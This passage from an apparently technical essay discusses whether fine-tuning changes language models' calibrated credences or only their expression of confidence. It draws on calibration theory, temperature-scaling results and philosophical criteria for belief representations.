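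Without a KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward responses, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. The output then no longer contains the original odds, so rescaling can't recover them, but the hidden states might still contain them.

Anyone with both checkpoints can recover a finite tilt directly, because

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{\beta}-\ln Z$$

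Two answers' values of this ratio differ by the same amount as their bonuses. In practice, training may stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its base.

The formula describes whole responses and does not refer to layers. Fine-tuning could reach $\pi^*$ by changing only the last layer or by changing every layer, so a depth profile cannot show whether fine-tuning tilted the base model's distribution.

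*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a reward model whose scores depended on wording. Answers with expressions of certainty averaged 0.8, those with expressions of doubt averaged −1.9, and plain answers scored highest, at 4.0. With $\beta=1$, the gap between the first two would multiply the odds of choosing certain over doubtful wording by about 14. The paper also found that models trained with RLHF still preferred expressions of certainty at the highest temperature available.

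### Why next-token loss favours calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses the same tilting operation to explain the calibration of base models. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one of two answers on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's log-odds by 0.44 whenever the model is that confident would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats, so training on next-token loss favors this correction.

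The paper proves that a model's confidence is calibrated if and only if its loss cannot be reduced by making its top answer more or less likely by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer.

The rest of the theory is only partly proven. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement the model can easily learn, and that these tilts are easy to learn when the model can predict its distribution of answers in advance. Training on rewards or preferences optimises a different objective, so it creates no general pressure to correct overconfidence.

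The paper tested the theory in more than 650 experiments. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Among successive checkpoints built from Mistral-7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, as the theory predicts, though this is only one series.

Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school mathematics. When they answered the same question many times, the most common answer was nearly always right but often lacked a large majority.

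Like the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, this theory is about outputs. It implies that a calibrated base model can estimate its own distribution of answers early in its response, but it does not establish at which layer the model does this or whether fine-tuning removes the ability.

### How much a single temperature repairs

An early result suggested that fine-tuning mostly rescales a model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF was badly calibrated, but that setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They presented this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

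Later work partly supports that warning. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the loss of calibration after RLHF varies from case to case. Their method, which predicts a separate temperature for each token, improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

A single temperature can still greatly improve calibration on multiple-choice questions. When Luo and colleagues fitted one on MMLU questions with known answers, the expected calibration error fell from 10.8% to 1.5% in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.8% to 5.2% in Gemma-3-27B. These results cover all questions, including those on which the base and fine-tuned models diverged in the middle of the network.

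Their method sets the temperature without using correct answers, partly by comparing how the two models' decoded predictions develop after they diverge. On Llama, starting this comparison at the layer of greatest divergence for each question gave an error of 2.4%. Starting it three-quarters of the way through the network for every question gave 2.8%. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so knowing exactly where the models diverged added little to the repair.

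Temperature scaling can produce a low calibration error without restoring the base model's odds. Overconfidence on one kind of question can cancel out underconfidence on another, and scaling does not reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's answers.

Further training can correct a model's confidence in ways that temperature scaling cannot, but it may also add new information. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) applied SFT to a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. A single temperature keeps the order of confidences for two-way answers, so the higher AUROC suggests that SFT did more than rescale them. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct,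 so the model may have learned a new confidence signal instead of recovering an old one.

### What would make an internal state a credence

Philosophers disagree about what a credence requires beyond a graded signal that the model's answers depend on. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. They treat each requirement as a matter of degree and argue that no single one is enough.

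The least demanding criterion is that a probe can read the truth of a statement from the hidden states. Keeling and Street object that the probe might instead be reading something correlated with truth, such as a desire, and that a belief-like signal need not come in degrees. Probes can also learn a feature that matches truth only in their training data. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes whose accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% after they added negated statements.

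By this criterion, credence survives late or distributed divergence whenever the base model's probe still gives the same scores, even if the fine-tuned model no longer uses the signal.

In Bayesian epistemology, a credence should change appropriately in response to new evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when given evidence that matched the question, and less confident when the evidence was irrelevant.

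This criterion separates temperature changes from tilts, which add a fixed bonus to one answer's log-odds. Suppose a clue should triple the odds of an answer, which adds 1.1 to its log-odds. If a model is otherwise like its base but has half the temperature, the clue adds 2.2, twice as much as it should. If the model has a tilt instead, the clue still adds 1.1, but the log-odds were already wrong before the clue.

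The same test could be run inside the network. If the middle layers of both models respond equally to the clue and only the outputs differ, late divergence would be a change in expression. If divergence is distributed across layers, measuring the response at each layer could show where it first changes, if at all.

A model's credences should cohere and should not depend on wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models can give quite different distributions of answers to paraphrases of the same question. Combining answers to several paraphrases better indicated which answers were wrong. A probability taken from one prompt may therefore be a poor measure of credence, whether or not the model has been fine-tuned.

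The two changes in the worked example also differ in coherence. Halving the temperature gives the model two probabilities for the same proposition. The first answer gets 0.78 when the model chooses among all three answers, but 0.69 when the model judges only whether that answer is correct, a question on which the base model's probabilities are 0.60 for yes and 0.40 for no. Adding a one-nat bonus to the first answer gives 0.80 in both cases.

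By this criterion, the rescaled output is better treated as a distorted expression of a more coherent credence. The tilted output could itself be a coherent credence, different from the base model's. Whether divergence is late or distributed, the place to look for credence is the layer whose probabilities are most coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the model use the representation to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the representation and checking whether the answers change. Truth directions from base models pass a simple version of this test in chat models, since adding them changes the chat models' answers.

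Smolin and Wilder tested the same idea through behaviour alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, bets and other decisions. They tested whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could be inferred from a model's answers to some questions and used to predict its answers to others.

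For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best of them, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable and often decided differently when the same choice was framed as a bet. The study did not compare base models with their fine-tuned versions.

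By this criterion, even a change confined to the last layer could be a change in credence. For example, a bet that risks three dollars to win one is worth taking only if the probability of winning is above 75%. A model that consistently acts on a probability of 70% should decline the bet, and one that consistently acts on 95% should accept it. If fine-tuning moves the model from 70% to 95% in its stated probabilities, bets and decisions, it has changed more than the model's expression. But if the higher number appears only in the probabilities the model assigns to answer letters, fine-tuning may have changed only expression. Distributed divergence that leaves all these choices the same would not count as a change in credence.

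The behavioural approach also raises the question of what has the credence. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. Comparing two models at the end of the prompt would miss the part of a credence that forms during the response.

It is also unclear which temperature reveals a credence. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the one used in training, usually 1, because the resulting probabilities reflect what the model learned about the next token. This argument works better for a base model than for a model trained on rewards. If reinforcement learning doubles all the logits, recovering the base model's estimates requires a temperature of 2, because a temperature of 1 gives the probabilities that training favoured.

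The base model's odds are a useful reference because they are often well calibrated, but they are not necessarily the fine-tuned model's real credences. Herrmann and Levinstein choose not to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes the weights, so by their standards a fine-tuned model could have different credences from its base model.
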